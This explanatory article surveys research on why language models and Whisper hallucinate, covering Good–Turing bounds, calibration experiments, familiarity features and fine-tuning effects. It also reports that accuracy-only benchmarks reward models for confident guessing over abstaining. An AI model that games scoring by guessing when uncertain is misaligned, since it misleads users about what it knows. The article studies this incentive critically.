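Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of further mentions that will concern people not yet seen is then about 20%. Alan Turing came up with the idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

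It works because any of the 1,000 mentions could just as easily have arrived last. The last mention introduces a new person only if none of the other 999 is about the same person, which is true of 200 of the 1,000. A mention that arrives after 999 others therefore has about a 20% chance of introducing somebody new, and the chance is nearly the same for the next mention.

The denominator is the number of mentions, not the number of people. If the other 800 mentions concern 100 famous people, with eight mentions each, the sample contains 300 people. Two-thirds of them appear once, but the estimate is still 200/1,000. Kalai and colleagues are a little imprecise about this in their introduction, where they write of 20% of "birthday facts" appearing once, but their formal definition divides by the number of training examples.

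The estimate gets more accurate as the sample grows. Kalai and colleagues cite an earlier result that, with 95% probability, an estimate based on 1,000 mentions is within 16 percentage points of the truth. For a million mentions, the margin is about half a point.

### A lower bound on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate of at least about the Good–Turing estimate, which they call the *monofact* rate. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with any given probability have the same average probability in text from the same source as the training text. For example, statements that the model would generate with a probability of one in a million each must also have an average probability of one in a million in such text.

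Their setting is generous to the model. The training text contains no errors, the world does not change, and each document is an independent sample with at most one fact. The theorem also needs far more possible falsehoods than facts. In its simplest form, it assumes that the training text gives no reason to expect one unseen statement more than another. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

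where n is the number of training documents. Suppose n is a million, the monofact rate is 20%, and there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements of this type.

The proof divides all possible statements into seen ones, which appear in the training text, and unseen ones, which do not. The Good–Turing estimate predicts that unseen statements will make up about 20% of further text. If a calibrated model generates all the statements in a group equally often, the group's total share of its output must match the group's share of the text. Seen statements can account for very little of the 20% within these groups, because the unseen ones vastly outnumber them. So about 20% of the model's output must be unseen statements. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and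 the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

This bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises every fact in the training text and picks random unseen statements at exactly the monofact rate. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

A program that only recites sentences from error-free training text makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program is badly calibrated. It gives zero probability to statements that will make up 20% of further text. The false birthdays arise because the model goes beyond the text without any information about which new statements are true. By the rule of thumb from the first section, they are not data bias, since a perfect copy of the data would not contain them.

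Base models tend to be calibrated because pretraining penalises them more when they give the actual text a lower probability. If the model gives some group of statements too little probability overall, raising the whole group's probability reduces the penalty, so training pushes in that direction. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made it less so. This fits the explanation, though calibration on multiple-choice questions is not quite the same as the calibration in the theorem.

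The 2023 formula gives no guarantee for birthdays, because each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives and the third term is therefore at least 300/364, or 82 percentage points. A weaker version of the theorem, which doesn't assume that unseen facts are about equally common, does even worse as the training text grows. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version guarantees nothing once the text is large enough compared with the number of possible falsehoods. For birthdays, a few hundred documents are enough.

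### Telling true statements from false ones

The 2023 theorem covers neither prompts nor "I don't know" answers. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 by relating a model's errors to a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. The test-taker has to separate true statements from errors in a set where half the items are true statements from the training source and half are errors picked at random.

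Any language model can serve as the test-taker. If there are E possible errors, the model marks a statement as valid when it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/E. For a model without prompts, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

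Suppose the model has no information about a person and gives each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model marks them all as invalid and δ is zero. It gets the false half of the test right and the true half wrong, for an error rate of 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

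The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. A falsehood that the model wrongly accepts is at least twice as likely to appear in the model's output as in the test. Calibration links true statements that the model wrongly rejects to errors in its output. If a fifth of real text falls below the threshold, about a fifth of the model's output must too, and very little of that can be true.

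For arbitrary facts, the training data contain nothing that would help with people whose birthdays they never give. The bound then depends on the *singleton rate*, which is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number N of training examples. An example answered "I don't know" counts towards N but can't be a singleton. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

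E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For birthdays, the second term is only about half a percentage point, but the third term shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives no useful lower bound on the error rate for 1,000 training examples, a lower bound of 7.7% for a million, and 18.9% for a billion.

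### Experiments with once-seen facts

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the theorem's kind of calibration is hard to measure in a large model. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used small models and generated the training data themselves, so they could vary the monofact rate and the miscalibration separately. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in 2026.

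The simplest models in the study were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. These models can hallucinate by joining the genre of one film to the year of another. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

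The theorem does not require the line to reach 100%, because the models' miscalibration also increased. Another possible reason for the rise is that the models trained on more repetitive data had fewer different facts to learn, since the number of statements was fixed.

Miao and Kearns then held the monofact rate fixed and made the models overconfident about some facts by counting those facts one extra time. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every statement twice had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged.

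They ran the experiment again with transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, using invented biographies with seven details each. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, T5-Small hallucinated about 40% less after they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Its accuracy when asked to complete a particular fact stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

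The timing of the repetition had opposite effects in different model designs. Repeating examples at the start of training did not reduce hallucination in the T5 models. In two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while late repetition increased it. Repetition at both stages helped neither type. These models are all old and small by present standards, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the fall in hallucination at an unchanged monofact rate is evidence that calibration matters.

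The improvement can reduce variety. Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making the model return to facts it has learned well, and they warn that such a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. Theorists have found a similar conflict between accuracy and *breadth*, the share of all valid statements that a model can produce. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies this conflict in abstract collections of languages. For any hallucination rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, the paper constructs a collection that a learner can generate at that rate and breadth. No learner can lower the rate on that collection by sacrificing breadth, or increase breadth by accepting more errors.

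Miscalibration can also increase hallucinations. Differentially private training protects the people in the data by limiting how much any single example can influence a model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that this training made models less calibrated and increased their hallucinations. This is compatible with the theorem, which only gives a minimum hallucination rate. Miscalibration lowers that minimum, but a model can still hallucinate far above it. Miscalibration can reduce hallucinations when the model becomes overconfident about true statements it has seen, but private training plausibly makes those statements harder to memorise.

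### What the theorem does not cover

Leaving out the first word of the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes the claim much stronger. Kalai and Vempala say in their introduction that the result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise answers "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the 2025 paper, says that hallucination is not inevitable for language models either, because they can abstain when they are uncertain.

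Abstention enters the 2025 formula through δ. Suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions and a model answers none. The model is then badly miscalibrated relative to the text, so δ is 90 percentage points and the minimum error rate falls to zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model must make errors if it abstains much more often than its training text does. Developers would need post-training to produce such a model, because pretraining rewards imitating the text.

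The theorem also doesn't cover systematic facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 is a poor model for this task, since a better model can answer correctly without having seen the answer in its training data.

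The theorem does not explain invented references, such as the nonexistent court cases that got lawyers fined $5,000 in 2023. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to academic papers to appear several times in the training text, because researchers list them on their CVs and many indexes include them. They suspect that models invent references for another reason, such as limited capacity to store so many details.

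*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) accepts statistical explanations of hallucination but, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, argues that they identify only the immediate causes. On this view, hallucination would persist even if developers dealt with those causes, because the models' design produces coherent text with no connection to the world. However, the theorem holds for any learning algorithm, and Miao and Kearns found the same pattern in bigram models, whose design has almost nothing in common with a transformer's. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model's design can still add errors of its own. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted that not everyone agrees on what counts as a hallucination.

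### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models for discouraging chatbots from abstaining more often. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. On such a test the guess earns 0.3 points on average, and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer costs one point, the guess is worth

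0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

so abstaining is better. The guess breaks even at a penalty of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the 30% guess | Chance of being right at which a guess breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing a birthday at random scores on average 1/365 of a point more than saying "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

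"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of mainstream tests. For a threshold t, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would be worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) The paper argues that adding a few separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because training a model to abstain would still lower its scores on all the other tests. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

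The arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is much less certain that tests of this kind are the main reason chatbots still guess, because the 2025 paper supports that claim only with the survey and an argument about incentives. It reports no experiment that changed the scoring and retrained a model. The argument has since passed peer review at *Nature*, where Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again claim, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

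### Errors and abstentions in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong guesses. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one and gives zero for an abstention, then puts the total on a scale from −100 to 100. Under these rules, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

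Scores on the first version of the test rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models tested in late 2025 scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, with 57% of its answers correct, but it scored only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

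In October 2026 the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it is wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its published rates imply that it is right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on about 5%, and abstains on most of the rest. Without the penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would be about nine points ahead of Carbon instead of eight behind.

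These results show that a leading model can abstain on more than a third of a difficult factual test and still outscore other models, if the scoring allows it. They don't test the theorem, because the models have all been post-trained and the questions are not limited to facts that appear once.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69%, although it is wrong on only 22% of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October version, at 4%. In the earlier September version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. MiniCPM5-1B almost always abstained when it did not have the right answer, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions it could answer.

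## What happens inside a language model when it meets an unfamiliar name

Chatbots decline to answer questions about some people and invent answers about others, so something inside the model must distinguish the names. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of that difference in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They asked it about the basketball player Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin.

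Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". Training text that begins this way usually goes on to name a sport, so a base model can be expected to guess one. When asked the same question in a chat format, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure by that name. Post-training had evidently added something that blocks the guess.

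### Reading and changing features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about it so far. Most of these numbers are involved in many unrelated computations, so reading them one at a time reveals little.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to break this list into parts that people can interpret. It approximates the list x as a sum:

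x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, each a is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of patterns in use, so only a few are active at once. Researchers call such a pattern a *feature* and label it by the texts that activate it. In 2024, Anthropic described features in Claude 3 Sonnet for San Francisco and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. These features responded to pictures as well as to names in many languages.

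A feature can be active on unfamiliar names without affecting the model's answers. To test for an effect, researchers change the list of numbers while the model is running. In *steering*, they add a multiple α of the feature's pattern and see whether the answer changes:

new x = x + αd

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used both techniques to look for features that track familiarity. They asked Gemma 2, an openly available model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They searched for features that were active on the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four categories. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for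 "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers tested how these features affected answers to 100 questions about unknown names. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, refused to answer some of them without any steering. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

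Steering also suggested how unfamiliarity might interfere with recall. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the place where the answer forms. These heads give less weight to unfamiliar names, and turning up the unknown-name feature made them give less weight to familiar names too.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet steering with them changed refusals in the chatbot version. Post-training therefore seems to have reused a signal the model already had. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) later presented a method for removing knowledge from a model based on features of this kind.

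### Refusal as the default

To see how such features connect, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. They used this copy to draw *attribution graphs*, diagrams of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced a particular word. For the Batkin question, they worked backwards from the first word of the apology.

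The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to chatbot conversations in general activate this group directly, so refusal appears to be the default. A group of unfamiliar-name features activates it further. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate the unfamiliar-name features, so these also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

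In the Jordan question, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. This suppresses the default refusal, so the model answers "Basketball".

The suppression can also happen when it should not. Asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, but several were weakly active for Karpathy, probably because his name was familiar. They suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his. Its information about his field then made a well-known deep learning paper a plausible guess.

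To test this explanation, the researchers altered the features in the original model:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Known-answer features turned up | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Known-answer features turned down | Sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" replace the answer |
| Jordan's sport | Unfamiliar-name features turned up | No refusal |
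| Batson's paper | Known-answer features turned up | The model invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Known-answer features turned down substantially | The model eventually refuses |

Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but the third does not. If unfamiliar-name features promote refusal, turning them up should have made the model less likely to answer about Jordan. The team also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal strengths to get interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

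The evidence is also narrow, because the account of hallucination rests on four chat questions put to one model. The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose to present successes. These cases show that a model can refuse by default and that a familiar name can switch the refusal off, but they do not show how many of a chatbot's inventions arise this way.

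### How far the model relies on these features

Large changes are a problem because they can push a model into states that no ordinary text produces. Ferrando and colleagues added patterns with about twice the magnitude of the list of numbers they were altering. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests whether the two features matter at the strengths they normally reach in Gemma 2 2B.

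The first tests supported the original findings. On 800 names held back for testing, the known-name and unknown-name features distinguished known from unknown names with scores of 0.87 and 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%.

Che and Li then changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name. When they set it to a high value that still occurs naturally, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they set it far beyond its natural range, abstention rose by 12 points.

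They also swapped feature values within 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Giving the known name the unknown name's value on the unknown-name feature reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention. No swap of either published feature had an effect clearly different from zero. The test can detect effects at natural strengths, since a direction associated with refusing instructions raised such refusals by 29 points.

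The information about familiarity may be spread over more than one feature. Che and Li repeated the swaps using the average difference between the model's numbers for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the value from unknown ones reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention. The reverse swap removed only 7% of it, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the first swap reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse swap removed 61%, so the two models seem to use the signal differently.

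This audit does not directly test the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features and used a different kind of dictionary. But they also made unnaturally strong changes, so the same doubt applies to their experiments.

Evidence from newer models is limited. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering familiarity changed refusals in Gemma-4-12B, but the experiment covered only athletes, with 42 cases per condition. The other models in that study never refused, so they had no refusals to change. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models tested on people's names. Some often said that they did not know the person, while others always produced a confident biography. Refusal by default therefore depends on how developers train each chatbot, and a mechanism found in one may be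 absent from another.

### Familiar names and known facts

Karpathy's case suggests that recognising a name and knowing facts about its bearer don't always go together. Che and Li tested this with 500 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they used a common name or a rare alias. One pair asked for the genre of *Battlefield Play4Free* and of "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names, which also activated the known-name feature more strongly.

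Copying all of the model's activations at the last token from the common-name question into the alias question recovered almost the whole gain, 10.6 points. Copying only the strength of the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The feature indicates that a name is familiar, but raising it does not help the model retrieve the facts.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found the same separation between familiarity and factual reliability in Bielik, a family of Polish models, and in two sizes of Gemma-4. The tests of the models' answers were all in Polish and covered only athletes.

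Some of what looks like familiarity may be spelling, because invented names can look odd. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* compared readings of a model's internal numbers with a simple program given only letter sequences. The program scored 0.79 at distinguishing real names from fabricated ones, against 0.86 to 0.93 for the internal readings. But spelling can't be the whole explanation, because the signal in the Bielik study also separated known names from real but unknown ones, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00.

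A model may also hold some information about whether its answer will be right, separate from whether it recognizes the name. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that a small Gemma chatbot had answered and found a feature whose strength just before the answer helped predict errors, with a score of 0.73. The same feature was active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The signal was not enough to prevent the errors, because the chatbot answered these questions anyway.

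### What determines the guess

Once a model does answer, its fine-tuning examples can influence what it makes up. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and developers use it in post-training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns one general-purpose "blind guess" from the examples whose answers it cannot work out. This guess is the distribution of answers P that gives the lowest total penalty over those examples:

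blind guess = the P that minimises Σ ℓ(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for each, and ℓ is the penalty. P does not depend on the question. If half the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C, the best blind guess gives B and C equal probability.

Kang and colleagues created this situation by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured familiarity by how well the model predicted the right answer before fine-tuning. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, only the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over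 the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

An experiment with trivia questions showed that it matters which training questions are paired with "I don't know". When researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with this phrase, the model said it more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to training questions at random, how often the model said it no longer depended on familiarity.

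The rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and receives a score for each, have a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters loses 1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model learned to guess if abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain if abstaining scored 0. This is direct evidence, from one small model, for the incentive to guess described in the previous section.

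For longer texts, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. Reward models can also fill gaps with assumptions. A standard one scored biographies and film plots much too high when the subject was unfamiliar, so Kang and colleagues trained a more cautious one. They used example texts written by Llama 2 7B itself. Its texts on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so they received low scores. Training with the cautious reward model raised the share of true facts in biographies to 64%, compared with 53% with the standard reward model and 47% with ordinary fine-tuning. For plots, the shares were 80%, 54% and 45%. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described a furry yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The one trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

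By the rule of thumb from the first section, a blind guess has two sources, the fine-tuning data and the model itself. The preference for B and C comes from the fine-tuning data, but which examples count as unfamiliar depends on the model. A model that had learned the answers in pretraining would have no reason to use the same default. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation works best for completely unfamiliar questions. It does not explain the case of Karpathy's paper very well, because there the model had enough information to choose the right field.

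### New facts that damage old ones

Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning can also cause errors about things the model already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each factual question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those datasets.

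The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. If training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. The damage came later. A straight-line formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

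Both quantities are shares of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percent. In the most extreme case, the team trained the model only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% by the fiftieth pass.

Labelling the unknown examples "I don't know" prevented most of the late decline. With equal numbers of known and unknown examples and early stopping, the model trained on the relabelled examples answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with the model trained without relabelling, it gave fewer wrong answers (about 22% of all questions, down from 57%) but also fewer right ones (about 36%, down from 43%).

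Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. They proposed that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without relying on what it knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B, but favour a different explanation. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained no unknown facts.

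They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had blended names such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two intermediate sets, they replaced one or two parts of each blended name with parts of identifiers. Each set had 10,000 places:

| Invented names | Similarity to real city names inside the model | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
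|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blended names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blended names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blended names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, the fall reached 39 points for blended names but stayed between 0 and 4 for identifiers. If the model were simply running out of storage, the identifiers should have caused a similar fall.

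Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a shared memory. If k is the internal representation of a name, learning a new fact changes the scores for an old one by

change = η × A × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, A depends on the answers, and the last factor measures how much the two names overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, because the two names have similar representations. The identifiers overlap less with real names, so training on them causes less of this error.

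The experiment counts against the earlier explanation, since the model had to learn unknown facts in every set. It doesn't quite rule that explanation out, because identifiers are easy to tell apart from city names, so a model could learn to answer without evidence only when identifiers are involved. Measurements inside the model favour interference, though. The representations of known names drifted by about 11% when the model learned blended names, but by only about 5% when it learned identifiers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another team's related finding that newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

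An error of this kind about Milan differs from a guess about Batkin. The pretraining text included Milan's country, and the model could name it until fine-tuning damaged that ability.

This damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation, in which they froze a copy of the model before it learned the new facts, then penalised the model whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, while the loss of known facts fell from about 15 points to 2. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. Training only the attention layers reduced the Alpaca loss to 0.9, but in the earlier experiment a model trained that way learned only 1% of the new facts.

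## Text from silence and descriptions of missing images

Some inputs contain nothing relevant, such as a recording of an empty room or a question about an X-ray that failed to upload. The transcript of silence should be blank, and the only accurate reply about a missing image is that it is missing. Speech recognisers and image-reading chatbots often produce fluent text instead.

### How Whisper produces text without speech

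OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. It had trained the system on 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying text, much of it not carefully checked. Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns the sound, in segments of up to 30 seconds, into lists of numbers. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability that depends on two things:

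P(next token | audio, text so far)

The preceding text helps the decoder because speech is ambiguous. "The sky" and "this guy" sound much alike, and the words before them usually make one more likely. But if the audio contains no speech, the decoder relies almost entirely on the preceding words and continues them much as a language model would. At the start of a transcript there are no preceding words either, so the output depends mostly on the model's prior.

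Whisper does have a safeguard. As Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) explain in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the decoder also gives a probability to a special "no speech" token, and by default the software discards a segment's text when this probability is above 0.6. However, this probability comes from the same decoder that writes the text, and no separately trained component checks whether anybody is speaking.

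The first large outside study of the problem was *Careless Whisper* by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024). They ran 13,140 short recordings, mostly about a sentence long, through Whisper. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia, a language impairment often caused by a stroke, tends to cause long pauses in speech. In one recording, the speaker says only a few words about bread and peanut butter. Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl when it transcribed the recording in April 2023, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash that May.

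To find invented text, the researchers ran every recording twice and manually checked those where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They confirmed invented passages in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times.

The 187 recordings produced 312 transcripts with made-up text over the two runs, and Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these as harmful. Some described violence that nobody had mentioned, and others contained invented names, family relationships or illnesses. A smaller group imitated a video presenter or directed the reader to a website.

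Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control recordings. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics. They suspected that pauses caused the gap, since 41% of the average aphasia recording contained no voice, compared with 15% of the average control recording.

Pauses seem to be only part of the explanation. Within the aphasia group, recordings with inventions were 42.4% voiceless, only slightly more than the 40.6% for the rest. In the study's statistical model, going from 15% to 41% voiceless multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.3. Aphasia multiplies the odds by a further 1.4 or so at the same level of silence, although that estimate is less certain.

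These rates are out of date. OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and when Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December, only 12 still produced inventions, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The researchers also ran the same recordings through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable inventions. This shows that nothing in the audio forced a system to invent text, but it isn't a fair comparison of overall error rates, because the researchers had selected the recordings for Whisper's failures.

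### Stock phrases

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave a later version, Whisper large-v3, 301,317 clips of silence, noise, animals, machines and other sounds without a human voice. The model output invented words for 40.3% of the clips.

The invented text was repetitive. "Thank you" made up 25% of the outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%, and the ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. Less common outputs included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from a volunteer captioning site, and "meow", a sound that some of the clips did contain.

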